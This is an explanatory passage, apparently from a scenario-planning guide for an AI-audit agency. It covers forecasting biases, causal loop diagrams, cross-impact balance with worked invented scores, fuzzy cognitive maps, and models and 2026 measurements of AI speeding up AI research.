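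The forecasters have a reasonable defence, because none of them saw both versions of the question, and those who read about Poland had learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may have overlooked. It makes sense to raise an estimate after learning of a new route, but the estimate for a break by any route should then rise at least as far, and people absorbed in a scenario rarely go back to correct it. This defence does not apply to the students who judged Linda, because they saw both statements.

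The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had a different objection. He argued that many such errors disappear if the question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that wording and training matter. The share of students who got the Linda question wrong fell to 56 per cent when they had to say which statement they would bet on. It was 36 per cent among graduate students with several statistics courses who rated the probability of each statement. To get frequencies, a facilitator can ask how many out of 100 futures that start like the present would include the event.

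Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability.

### What scenario exercises do to people's estimates

Scenarios can still correct the common mistake of being too sure of a single estimate. In experiments Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as market share or profit margin, and they widened those ranges after working with scenarios. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because people find coherent stories too believable and so take seriously some outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

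Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts' forecasts for many years, found that experts who worked through scenarios of several different futures came to think each of them more likely. According to notes on Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, open-minded experts can end up giving alternatives probabilities that sum to more than one, which cannot be right if only one of the alternatives can happen.

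Both results can hold because the questions were different. Suppose the agency's director expects the unit to audit between 20 and 30 models in 2030, then changes this to between 5 and 60 after reading the scenarios. The range has widened, as it did for Schoemaker's students, which is an improvement if the director was overconfident. Now suppose the director first gives each of the four scenarios a 25 per cent chance, then raises each to 40 per cent after imagining them in detail. A range can widen without any inconsistency, but these probabilities now total 160 per cent, and those of competing futures must add up to 100. If the facilitator scales them back to 100 per cent, each scenario returns to 25 per cent, so the exercise has not changed the director's view of which future is more likely.

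Open-minded people may be more easily misled by first-round scenarios because they respond more to what they learn. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, the more open-minded experts changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount they should have, and the others by 19 per cent. Changing beliefs readily is useful after a real event, but a scenario is not evidence that anything has happened.

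A little training may help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour's training in probability judgement improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with an untrained group, in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The tournament questions were resolved while the tournaments were running, so the gain may not carry over to a question about 2030.

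The evidence on confidence is more mixed than Schoemaker's result suggests. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did have one, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts after reading scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues tested people closer to real decision makers. Experts at an American state transport department and a seaport judged 16 and 15 proposed investments respectively, such as roads and rail lines, before and after a one-day scenario workshop. Their average confidence hardly changed. At the port, it went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

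The average concealed how often individual judgements changed. The experts changed their advice, their confidence or both in 55 per cent of the judgements at the transport department and 69 per cent at the port. They became more favourable to investments that would be useful in the scenario they had studied and less favourable to others. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments. These studies had no control group either, and cannot show that the new judgements were better.

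### The case for starting with simple scenarios

Despite these faults, Wack thought it almost impossible to start with anything better than simple scenarios. He wanted the first set to produce understanding, and did not expect anyone to act on it. His planners worked through the obvious uncertainties in detail and learned how these affected one another, and therefore which outcomes could not happen. He also considered the surprise-free scenario essential, although such a future rarely happens, because managers recognise their own outlook in it. They are likely to reject the whole set if every scenario is alien to them.

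Many teams now stop at the stage that Wack regarded as preparation. Hines, a futurist, says teams largely forgot the practice of writing two successive sets because the single-set grid promoted by the consultancy Global Business Network became popular. He finds this understandable, since one set costs less than two.

The transport studies are some evidence that a single set of simple scenarios can be enough to change people's minds. Phadnis and colleagues built their four scenarios with a grid, and the experts still revised most of their judgements. Those experts had specific investments to judge, unlike the managers at Shell in 1971. Perhaps simple scenarios are more useful when people apply them to a definite choice.

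Wack's argument for a first set of scenarios is convincing, because a team has to write down its simple view before anyone can find what is wrong with it. But a team that already knows its field well might start by studying the actors, as Shell's planners could have done if they had known in 1971 what they knew a year later. Either way, the purchase of the reactor company is a good reason not to commit money based on a first set.

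### A checklist for the agency's four scenarios

The agency's reviewers put these questions to *Sprint*, *Joint inspection*, *Closed blocs* and *Common standard*.

- *Could the team have written the set without research?* Largely, yes. The pace of AI and relations between the leading states are what most people would name first. The full unit also does badly in every scenario, so the set argues against building it before anyone has studied the question. The writers should add the ghost scenario, which is the director's own expectation, and list what would have to happen for it to come true.

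- *Does anything clash with a predetermined element?* In *Common standard*, private firms train enough auditors in 2029 to sell audits, although senior auditors are scarce in every scenario. The firms would have to hire senior staff from somewhere, most likely from the agency, which nevertheless still has all 200 of its people at the end of 2030.

- *Would knowing one factor change the estimate of the other?* Probably. Fast progress might frighten the leading states into an agreement, or it might give each of them a reason to race. The team assumed that neither happens, and has no argument for this.

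- *Does anyone keep acting against their own interests?* In *Sprint* the agency spends 18 months examining models that developers have already replaced, and never changes its methods. In *Closed blocs* hospitals keep buying systems that nobody will document for them. No developer responds to the audit unit in any scenario, because the team left such responses out.

- *Do the trends ever break?* They do so only once in each slow scenario, when progress slows after 2028. In the fast scenarios nothing interrupts progress. The attack on payment systems happens only in *Joint inspection*, though it could happen in the others. The writers should try it in *Closed blocs*, once before the unit starts full work in early 2029 and once after.

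- *Which story will the director remember, and how likely is it?* Probably *Joint inspection*, because of the attack. It also needs an agreement, a testing centre, AI systems that take over most AI research, and the loss of the best auditors. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about one chance in three. Before showing the director the story, the reviewers should ask how likely the unit is to lose its best auditors for any reason.

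- *Can the probabilities add up to 100 per cent?* Not yet. The team's definitions of fast and slow progress leave a gap: if AI systems take over AI research during 2030, none of the four scenarios applies.

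## Mapping feedback loops and testing which scenarios hold together

The agency's team can use desk analysis to fix two of the faults its reviewers found. The actors in the four scenarios do not respond to one another, and the team treated the pace of AI and relations between the leading states as independent when they probably are not. To add the missing responses, the team draws a causal loop diagram, a map of what causes what. It then uses cross-impact balance, a scoring method, to find out which outcomes support one another.

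### Drawing a causal loop diagram

The team starts by choosing variables, which must be things that can rise or fall, such as the number of serious AI incidents a year rather than "AI". Single events do not belong in the diagram either. The Systems Thinker (1992), a newsletter about system dynamics, gives the example of a broken pump, which should enter the diagram as pump breakdowns throughout the plant. So the agency's team replaces the attack on payment systems with the yearly number of such attacks.

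A signed arrow joins each cause to its effect. A plus means that more of the cause makes the effect larger than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it makes the effect smaller. Beginners often think a plus means that the effect goes up, whatever the cause does. SERC's *Using Causal Loop Diagrams to depict feedback loops*, a guide for teachers, therefore recommends the letters S and O, for "same" and "opposite". In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published by The Systems Thinker, John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps the plus and minus signs because the letters do not work for things that accumulate. For example, an agency that hires ten people one month and five the next is hiring less, but its staff still grows.

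Sterman also warns against drawing arrows for mere correlations. Ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but selling less ice cream would not reduce murders. If an arrow seems to need both signs, it probably combines two causal paths. Strict AI rules, for instance, raise developers' costs, but they may also make customers trust the products and buy more, so the team draws each path separately. An arrow that needs a lot of explanation usually skips an intermediate step. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* (2016) put "production pressure" between "demand" and "quality", and the agency could put "time spent on testing" between "rivalry" and "incidents".

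Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay that is long compared with the others in the diagram. The team then looks for loops and works out whether each one is reinforcing or balancing. Sterman calls counting the minus signs in a loop the fast way. An odd number makes the loop balancing, and an even number, including zero, makes it reinforcing. His "right way" is to imagine a small rise in one variable and trace its effects around the loop. If they raise the variable further, the loop is reinforcing, and if they lower it, the loop is balancing. This takes longer but does not rely on a correct count.

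### Three loops in AI development

The agency's team draws three loops.

- *Rivalry and speed.* Faster progress at one developer makes its rivals more afraid of falling behind (+). Their fear leads them to spend more on speed (+), the spending speeds up their own progress (+), and this makes the first developer move faster still (+). The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing.

- *Incidents and regulation.* Faster progress leads to more serious incidents (+, after a delay). Incidents increase public concern (+), concern leads to stricter rules (+, after a longer delay), and stricter rules slow progress (−). One minus sign makes the loop balancing.

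- *Investment and revenue.* More investment buys more computing power (+, after a delay while builders finish the data centres). Computing power makes the models more capable (+), capable models bring in more revenue (+), and revenue attracts more investment (+). This loop is reinforcing too, and it can run downwards, as when investors desert the industry in one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario.

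Rivalry also affects incidents if developers gain speed by cutting back on safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) builds this trade-off into a mathematical model of an AI race. Participants who follow safety procedures give up part of their gains, while those who ignore them move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have gained. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have since modelled firms racing towards artificial general intelligence. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three work, their analysis centres on how resources spent on moving faster cannot also go into safety. These models show what follows from the trade-off but do not measure how large it is. To find that out, the agency would have to ask developers how long their testing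 delays a release.

The regulation loop also needs a variable for its goal, which is the number of incidents the public will tolerate. Sterman points out that every balancing loop has a goal, and recommends writing it into the diagram so that people ask who sets it. If people get used to incidents, the number they tolerate rises and the pressure for rules weakens, although nobody has decided that it should.

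Audits can form their own balancing loop. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of periodic audits that detect and correct bias in AI systems. The correction matters to the agency because an audit has no balancing effect unless somebody can act on its findings, but in *Sprint* the developer has already replaced the model by the time the auditors report.

A project from the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, traced the path from AI capability through harm and public anger to regulation, and found loss and delay at every step. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026) also describes a loop that the agency's team had missed. Faster progress makes the economy more dependent on AI, which raises revenue (+). The revenue pays for lobbying against restrictions (+), lobbying loosens the rules (−), and strict rules would have slowed progress (−). The two minus signs cancel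 out, so the loop is reinforcing and progress continues.

Some published instructions would lead the team to mislabel this loop as balancing. Alberta CoLab's *Causal Loop Diagram* reverses the counting rule, labelling loops with an even number of minus signs as balancing. The Open University's *causal loop diagrams* treats any loop that mixes the two kinds of link as balancing, which is also wrong in this case. The team can settle the question by following a change round the loop. More progress leads to more revenue, more lobbying, looser rules and still more progress, so the loop is reinforcing.

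A quick remedy can also be part of a longer loop that undoes it. The 2016 guidelines give the example of drinking to relieve stress, which adds to the stress in the long run. Voluntary safety commitments may work in a similar way. They calm the public now, but in the AI Safety Camp model they also make binding rules seem less necessary, and developers set low standards and report on themselves.

The signs do not show which loop will dominate. The project's team explored this with a small model in which a limit, such as regulation, tightens in response to the gap between AI's capacity and the limit. If the limit responds faster than capacity accelerates, capacity eventually levels off. If the two rates are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if the limit is slower, capacity keeps growing exponentially. The other settings change only the timing and the final level. An agency can learn from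 this that a response that always comes may still come too slowly. But the result depends on the model's equations. The project's larger model is also weak evidence about the world. Its builders took implausible results as a reason to reconsider its logic, so a plausible result confirms little, and they had not yet tested how much the results change with different settings.

Readers can't tell from an arrow in a diagram whether it is based on a study or a hunch. Jalali and Beaulieu think diagrams have had less scrutiny on this point than numerical models, and in *Strengthening a Weak Link* they check whether published diagrams come with a plain-language account of the methods. The agency's team keeps a list with one line per arrow, giving the reason for it and who proposed it.

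### How cross-impact balance works

A diagram with several loops can produce many futures, but the director needs only a few. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001 to find combinations of outcomes that are consistent with each other. Researchers had used related methods since 1968, but critics objected to basing complicated calculations on expert judgements. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a version that requires users only to add and compare.

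The team lists its factors and gives each one two or more states. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor directly promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3, with 0 for no influence. To test a combination, the team picks one state for each factor, then adds up the scores that every state, chosen or not, receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if each factor's chosen state has a total at least as high as that of any other state of the same factor.

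In symbols, C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) is the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and z<sub>i</sub> is the state chosen for factor i. A combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l that it could take,

Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l).

Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. That makes 243 combinations, and only two are consistent: either everybody is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Checking the states in pairs, as CFG did, would not reveal this, because it only shows whether two states can coexist. Cross-impact balance also rejects combinations in which every pair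 is possible but several influences together push a factor towards a different state.

### The agency's eight combinations

The agency's team adds a third factor, the rules on AI developers, because it is part of the loop from incidents to regulation. Rules are strict if the developers' home governments can block the release of a model that fails a test, and light otherwise. The team also counts any progress that is not fast as slow, to close the gap its reviewers found in the definitions of pace.

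These are the team's invented scores.

| Influence of | on fast pace | on rivalry | on strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow pace | | −1 | −1 |
| Rivalry | +2 | | −2 |
| Agreement | −2 | | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | |
| Light rules | +1 | +1 | |

The scores for slow pace, agreement and light rules have the same size but the opposite sign. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that cancel out like this, because whatever promotes one state works against the alternatives.

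The team scored the effect of rivalry on fast progress at +2 because rivals spend more and test less. They scored the effect of fast progress on rivalry at +2 because the state in the lead has more to gain, and its effect on strict rules at +1 because fast progress causes more incidents. They scored the effect of rivalry on strict rules at −2 because governments in a race do not want to hold back their own developers.

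The combination of fast pace, rivalry and light rules passes the consistency test because each state scores higher than its alternative. Fast pace gets +2 from rivalry and +1 from light rules, for a total of +3, against −3 for slow pace. Rivalry gets +2 from fast pace and +1 from light rules, so it also scores +3, against −3 for its alternative. Strict rules get +1 from fast pace and −2 from rivalry, for a total of −1, so light rules score +1.

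With strict rules instead, fast pace and rivalry each receive +2 and −1, for a total of +1, and both still score higher than their alternatives. The scores for the rules are unchanged, at −1 for strict and +1 for light, so this combination fails only because strict rules score lower than light ones.

| Combination | Fast pace | Rivalry | Strict rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, rivalry, light | +3 | +3 | −1 | survives |
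| Fast, rivalry, strict | +1 | +1 | −1 | fails on rules |
| Fast, agreement, light | −1 | +3 | +3 | fails on all three |
| Fast, agreement, strict | −3 | +1 | +3 | fails on pace and relations |
| Slow, rivalry, light | +3 | 0 | −3 | fails on pace |
| Slow, rivalry, strict | +1 | −2 | −3 | fails on all three |
| Slow, agreement, light | −1 | 0 | +1 | fails on rules |
| Slow, agreement, strict | −3 | −2 | +1 | survives |

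*Sprint* holds together with light rules and *Common standard* with strict ones. *Joint inspection* and *Closed blocs* fail whichever rules they are paired with, which rules out two corners of the original grid.

The failures suggest what the dropped scenarios would turn into. *Closed blocs* with light rules fails only because rivalry speeds up progress, and if the team changes the pace to fast, it becomes *Sprint*. *Joint inspection* with strict rules fails most badly on pace, and with slow progress it becomes *Common standard*. Weimer-Jehle uses repeated corrections like these to search for consistent combinations, but they are not a timeline. If the team corrects every failing factor at once, *Joint inspection* with strict rules ends up alternating between two combinations that each fail on all three factors.

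A combination can also fail because its cause is missing from the table. In *Closed blocs*, progress slows because new models bring only small improvements, not because of relations or rules. If the team adds a technical limit that scores −3 on fast pace, fast and slow tie at 0 and *Closed blocs* with light rules survives. The agency sets this scenario aside because it considers such a strong limit unlikely, but notes that it should bring the scenario back if progress slows. The attack on payment systems, which led to the treaty in *Joint inspection*, can still happen in either of the surviving scenarios.

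The scenarios that hold together are only lists of states, which still have to be turned into stories. Tori, te Boveldt and Keseru did this for urban transport in five cities, using cross-impact balance to get raw scenarios and creative workshops to add narratives and pictures. *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* notes that with more than a few dozen factors, a full search of the combinations can take too much computing, and proposes splitting the table into smaller linked ones. Three to six factors are enough for a first attempt, and Weimer-Jehle (2023) works through an example step by step in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*.

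### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Cross-impact balance finds stable combinations, but some systems keep changing, and a fuzzy cognitive map can show this. It is a causal loop diagram in which every arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 and every factor has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). To update a factor, the analyst multiplies each cause's value by the weight of its arrow, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Repeating this for all the factors leads to a steady state, a repeating cycle, or values that never settle into either.

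Suppose rivalry is always present and promotes fast progress with a weight of 0.5. Fast progress leads to strict rules with a weight of 0.6, and strict rules hold back fast progress with a weight of −0.8. In the simplest version, a factor is present if its sum is above zero and absent otherwise. If the map starts with fast progress and no strict rules, the first update brings in the rules. Fast progress stops in the second update, because 0.5 minus 0.8 is negative. The rules lapse in the third because there is no fast progress to prompt them, and fast progress starts again in the fourth. The map repeats these four steps forever, so a team that tested only for stable combinations would find none.

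In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) had a language model draw such a map from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. The map had 15 factors and settled into a four-step cycle that the article never described. First, people use generative AI widely and human knowledge grows. This helps leaders govern ethically, though risks appear. Then falsehoods spread while education improves. Finally, AI comes into wide use again, this time without ethical leadership.

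This is a good way to find out what an argument implies, but the cycle reflects the article and how a machine read it, and is little evidence of how AI will develop. The steps also don't correspond to a set number of months. The map depends on the choice of language model as well. A second model produced a map of 20 factors from the same article. The combined map had 24, so the two maps shared only 11. On a shorter text, though, a map drawn by a person and one drawn by a language model led to the same cycles despite having different numbers of factors. The same team applied the method to US-Chinese rivalry in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026), using Graham Allison's essay on the danger of war between a dominant power and a rising one.

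### Story and simulation

Another approach, known as story and simulation, alternates between writers and modellers. The writers produce a storyline, the modellers turn it into numbers and run a model, and the writers revise any parts that conflict with the results.

Energy researchers often use this approach. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, describes the Genese project, in which the lab uses cross-impact balance to find consistent combinations of social changes that affect electricity demand. The lab's partners work out how demand would change and test the results in models of the energy system and the electricity market.

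The agency can try this on *Sprint* with simple arithmetic. Suppose four developers each release a new model every three weeks, or about 70 models a year in total. If an audit takes ten people three months, 120 auditors can complete 48 a year. More staff would clear the backlog, but each audit would still end about ten weeks after the developer had replaced the model. An agency in this position would eventually look for a faster kind of audit instead of asking for more people, so the writers have to change the story.

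Translating scenarios into numbers is the weak point, since a phrase such as "strong public support" could mean almost any figure. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) tried to make this step easier to check. They had a language model play a panel of experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, scored how the factors influence each other, and turned one chosen path into inputs for energy models. Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the argument for any figure. They also note that a combination of states can pass the consistency test and still not make a coherent story.

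### Opinions in numerical form

The director's team made up the twelve scores that eliminated half of the scenarios. Even in a real agency the scores would be opinions, and writing them as numbers does not make them better informed. The AI Safety Camp team uses the term "reification trap" for the way a precise number makes a poorly understood idea look settled. Its members say they experienced the opposite, because every assumption they had to put into numbers turned out to be less certain than they had thought. That is believable for people who build a model, but a director who sees only the surviving scenarios does not see how uncertain the assumptions are. The director's team should therefore show the scores along with the result.

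The best reply to the objection is that scores let people disagree more precisely than sentences do. The agency's reviewers had already noticed that fast progress might either set the leading states racing or frighten them into an agreement. Everyone could have accepted a sentence saying that fast progress "will affect relations". If the analysts score this influence separately before they discuss it, one may write +2 and another −2, and the team can calculate whether the difference matters. The same two combinations hold together for any score from −1 to +3. At −2, fast progress with rivalry and light rules no longer holds together, leaving only slow progress with agreement and strict rules. Analysts who wrote 0 and +3 therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, but those who wrote +2 and −2 need to look for evidence.

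The results are more sensitive to the score for how fast progress influences strict rules. Raising it from +1 to +2 produces a tie, so *Sprint* can have either kind of rules. At +3, only the version with strict rules remains consistent.

The team can also vary all the scores at once. If each of the twelve scores is equally likely to be one point lower, unchanged or one point higher, the two consistent scenarios each remain so in 89 per cent of cases. Fast progress with rivalry and strict rules becomes consistent in 26 per cent, and slow progress with agreement and light rules in 20 per cent. *Joint inspection* and *Closed blocs* never become consistent. These percentages show how much the result depends on the exact scores, not how likely each future is.

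Ross and Ross varied their scores in a more refined way. Their panel gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, and the computer varied the least certain scores the most, with a typical spread of 1.5 points at the lowest level and 0.2 at the highest. The spread also grew for later years. This method is worth copying if the experts' confidence reflects how reliable their scores are. Here, one language model played all five experts and was instructed to be argumentative, so neither their confidence nor their disagreements can count as independent judgement. Ross and Ross note that human panels have faults too, since they are usually small and hand-picked, can be swayed by a dominant member, and seldom record dissent.

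Averaging the scores would hide dissent again. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) instead gives more weight to experts whose predictions differ most from the group's. In one test, an expert who started with half of the total weight ended up with between 8 and 13 per cent, depending on the question. But an expert may differ from the group because they are wrong. The seven "experts" in the test were also random distortions of a single map of stroke risk. The agency would do better to use how much each expert differs from the group to decide whom to question first.

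Varying the scores shows the team which opinions matter most, though it cannot reveal a factor nobody thought of or an error all the experts share. For the agency, the two that matter most are about how governments would behave. The team therefore passes the two surviving scenarios to the players of the game and asks them whether fast progress would push the leading states into a race or an agreement, and whether a government in the middle of a race would accept strict rules after a serious incident. Their answers may give the team a reason to change a score.

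## Calculating a feedback loop: AI that speeds up AI research

The loops on the agency's diagram have signs but no strengths, so the team cannot tell how fast any of them would run. Researchers have tried to measure the strengths for one loop, in which better AI systems do more AI research, which improves AI software and makes the systems better still. The pace of events in *Sprint* depends on this loop.

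### From the loop to a formula

Software efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better software had cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency in seven years.

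Cumulative research effort is all the work ever put into improving the software. The number *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes the software about 1.4 times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research in a month. To double cumulative research effort, the AI systems have to do as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But software efficiency has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>, and the systems work that much faster. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

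time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2 ÷ 2<sup>r</sup> = 2<sup>1−r</sup>.

If *r* is above 1, speed grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, the work grows faster, so each doubling takes longer. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of research takes 4 months.

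| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings of research | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 15.5 months | 64-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months | 32-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 27 months | 16-fold |

Doubling times for software efficiency change by a slightly different ratio, 2<sup>1/r−1</sup>, but they also shorten when *r* is above 1 and lengthen when it is below 1. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times for research shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 31 months. That cannot happen, so at least one assumption must fail before then.

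The formula shows a problem with the timeline in *Sprint*, where AI systems are doing most AI research by mid-2029 and new models appear every few weeks. If each doubling of research produces one new model, going from a new model every four months to one every three weeks takes about 26 months, even at *r* = 1.2. The writers have to move the start of automated research to early 2027 or find another reason for the frequent releases.

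### Where the assumptions fail

The formula ignores the fact that people still do part of the research, and that two AI researchers may not get twice as much done as one, since they can duplicate each other's work. It also assumes that *r* stays constant, although the easiest improvements usually come first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. The Decoder describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each further 1 per cent took people roughly 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models, starting from an already highly optimised version, made only small contributions.

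A loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if the cost of that step falls to zero, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI starts to improve the other part too.

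Experiments are another bottleneck, because a training run takes time however clever the researcher is. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4 months, one of which is spent on training runs that AI cannot shorten. If every later doubling also needs a month for such runs, five doublings take 16.6 months instead of 15.5. The difference is small at first, but no doubling can take less than a month, so progress eventually settles at a very fast but steady rate instead of accelerating without limit.

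A shortage of chips for experiments matters much more. Suppose that doubling the work of the AI researchers, without more chips to test their ideas, multiplies total research output by only 1.4, which is half a doubling. This halves *r* in the formula from 1.2 to 0.6, so research that would have kept accelerating slows down instead. Each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, and five take almost 38 months.

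The strength of this shortage is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. As an easy way to learn more, the group suggests that developers ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The agency could put the same questions to any developer willing to answer.

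Assuming a fixed number of chips causes an error in the other direction, because it leaves out the slower investment loop on the agency's diagram, in which AI revenue pays for more chips. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of these loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. A research loop of 0.6 and an investment loop of 0.5 would therefore make progress accelerate together, though neither would alone.

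### Three models of the loop

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to the simple formula. Eth and Davidson use past research effort and software progress to judge whether diminishing returns would stop an automated loop, and conclude that feedback could overcome them. The result depends mainly on *r*. People did nearly all of that past research, so the estimate applies to research done by AI only if it yields the same returns.

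Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and multiply their strengths. The first link is *r*, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. For the other links they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

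They compare this threshold with a rough estimate for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In early 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Sixteen points later, Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. That is 9 per cent a point, so 4.5 points raise research effort by just under half instead of doubling it. The researchers think four is probably too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But the gain per point seems to be growing, in which case an average over 16 points understates the most recent gains. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

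The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a model that simulates AI progress over time and estimates when milestones will be reached. Its staff choose a range for each uncertain number, and each run of the model draws one value from each range. The results depend heavily on "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The main output is the arrival date of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

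These models are useful for different questions. An agency that only wants to know whether *Sprint* is possible can use the threshold from Cunningham and colleagues and ask what would push the loop over it. To judge whether auditors will be in place in time, the agency needs dates, which require many more assumptions.

### Measurements from 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't directly measure how much faster the work went. If the tasks Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, so the true speedup could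 be higher.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

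METR staff read the private version. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. They also spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Their findings appeared on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

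According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is a twofold speed-up, though its staff would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. They attribute perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Training compute cannot be the cause, because Anthropic did not start expanding it any faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they do not account for how long it has lasted.

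Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

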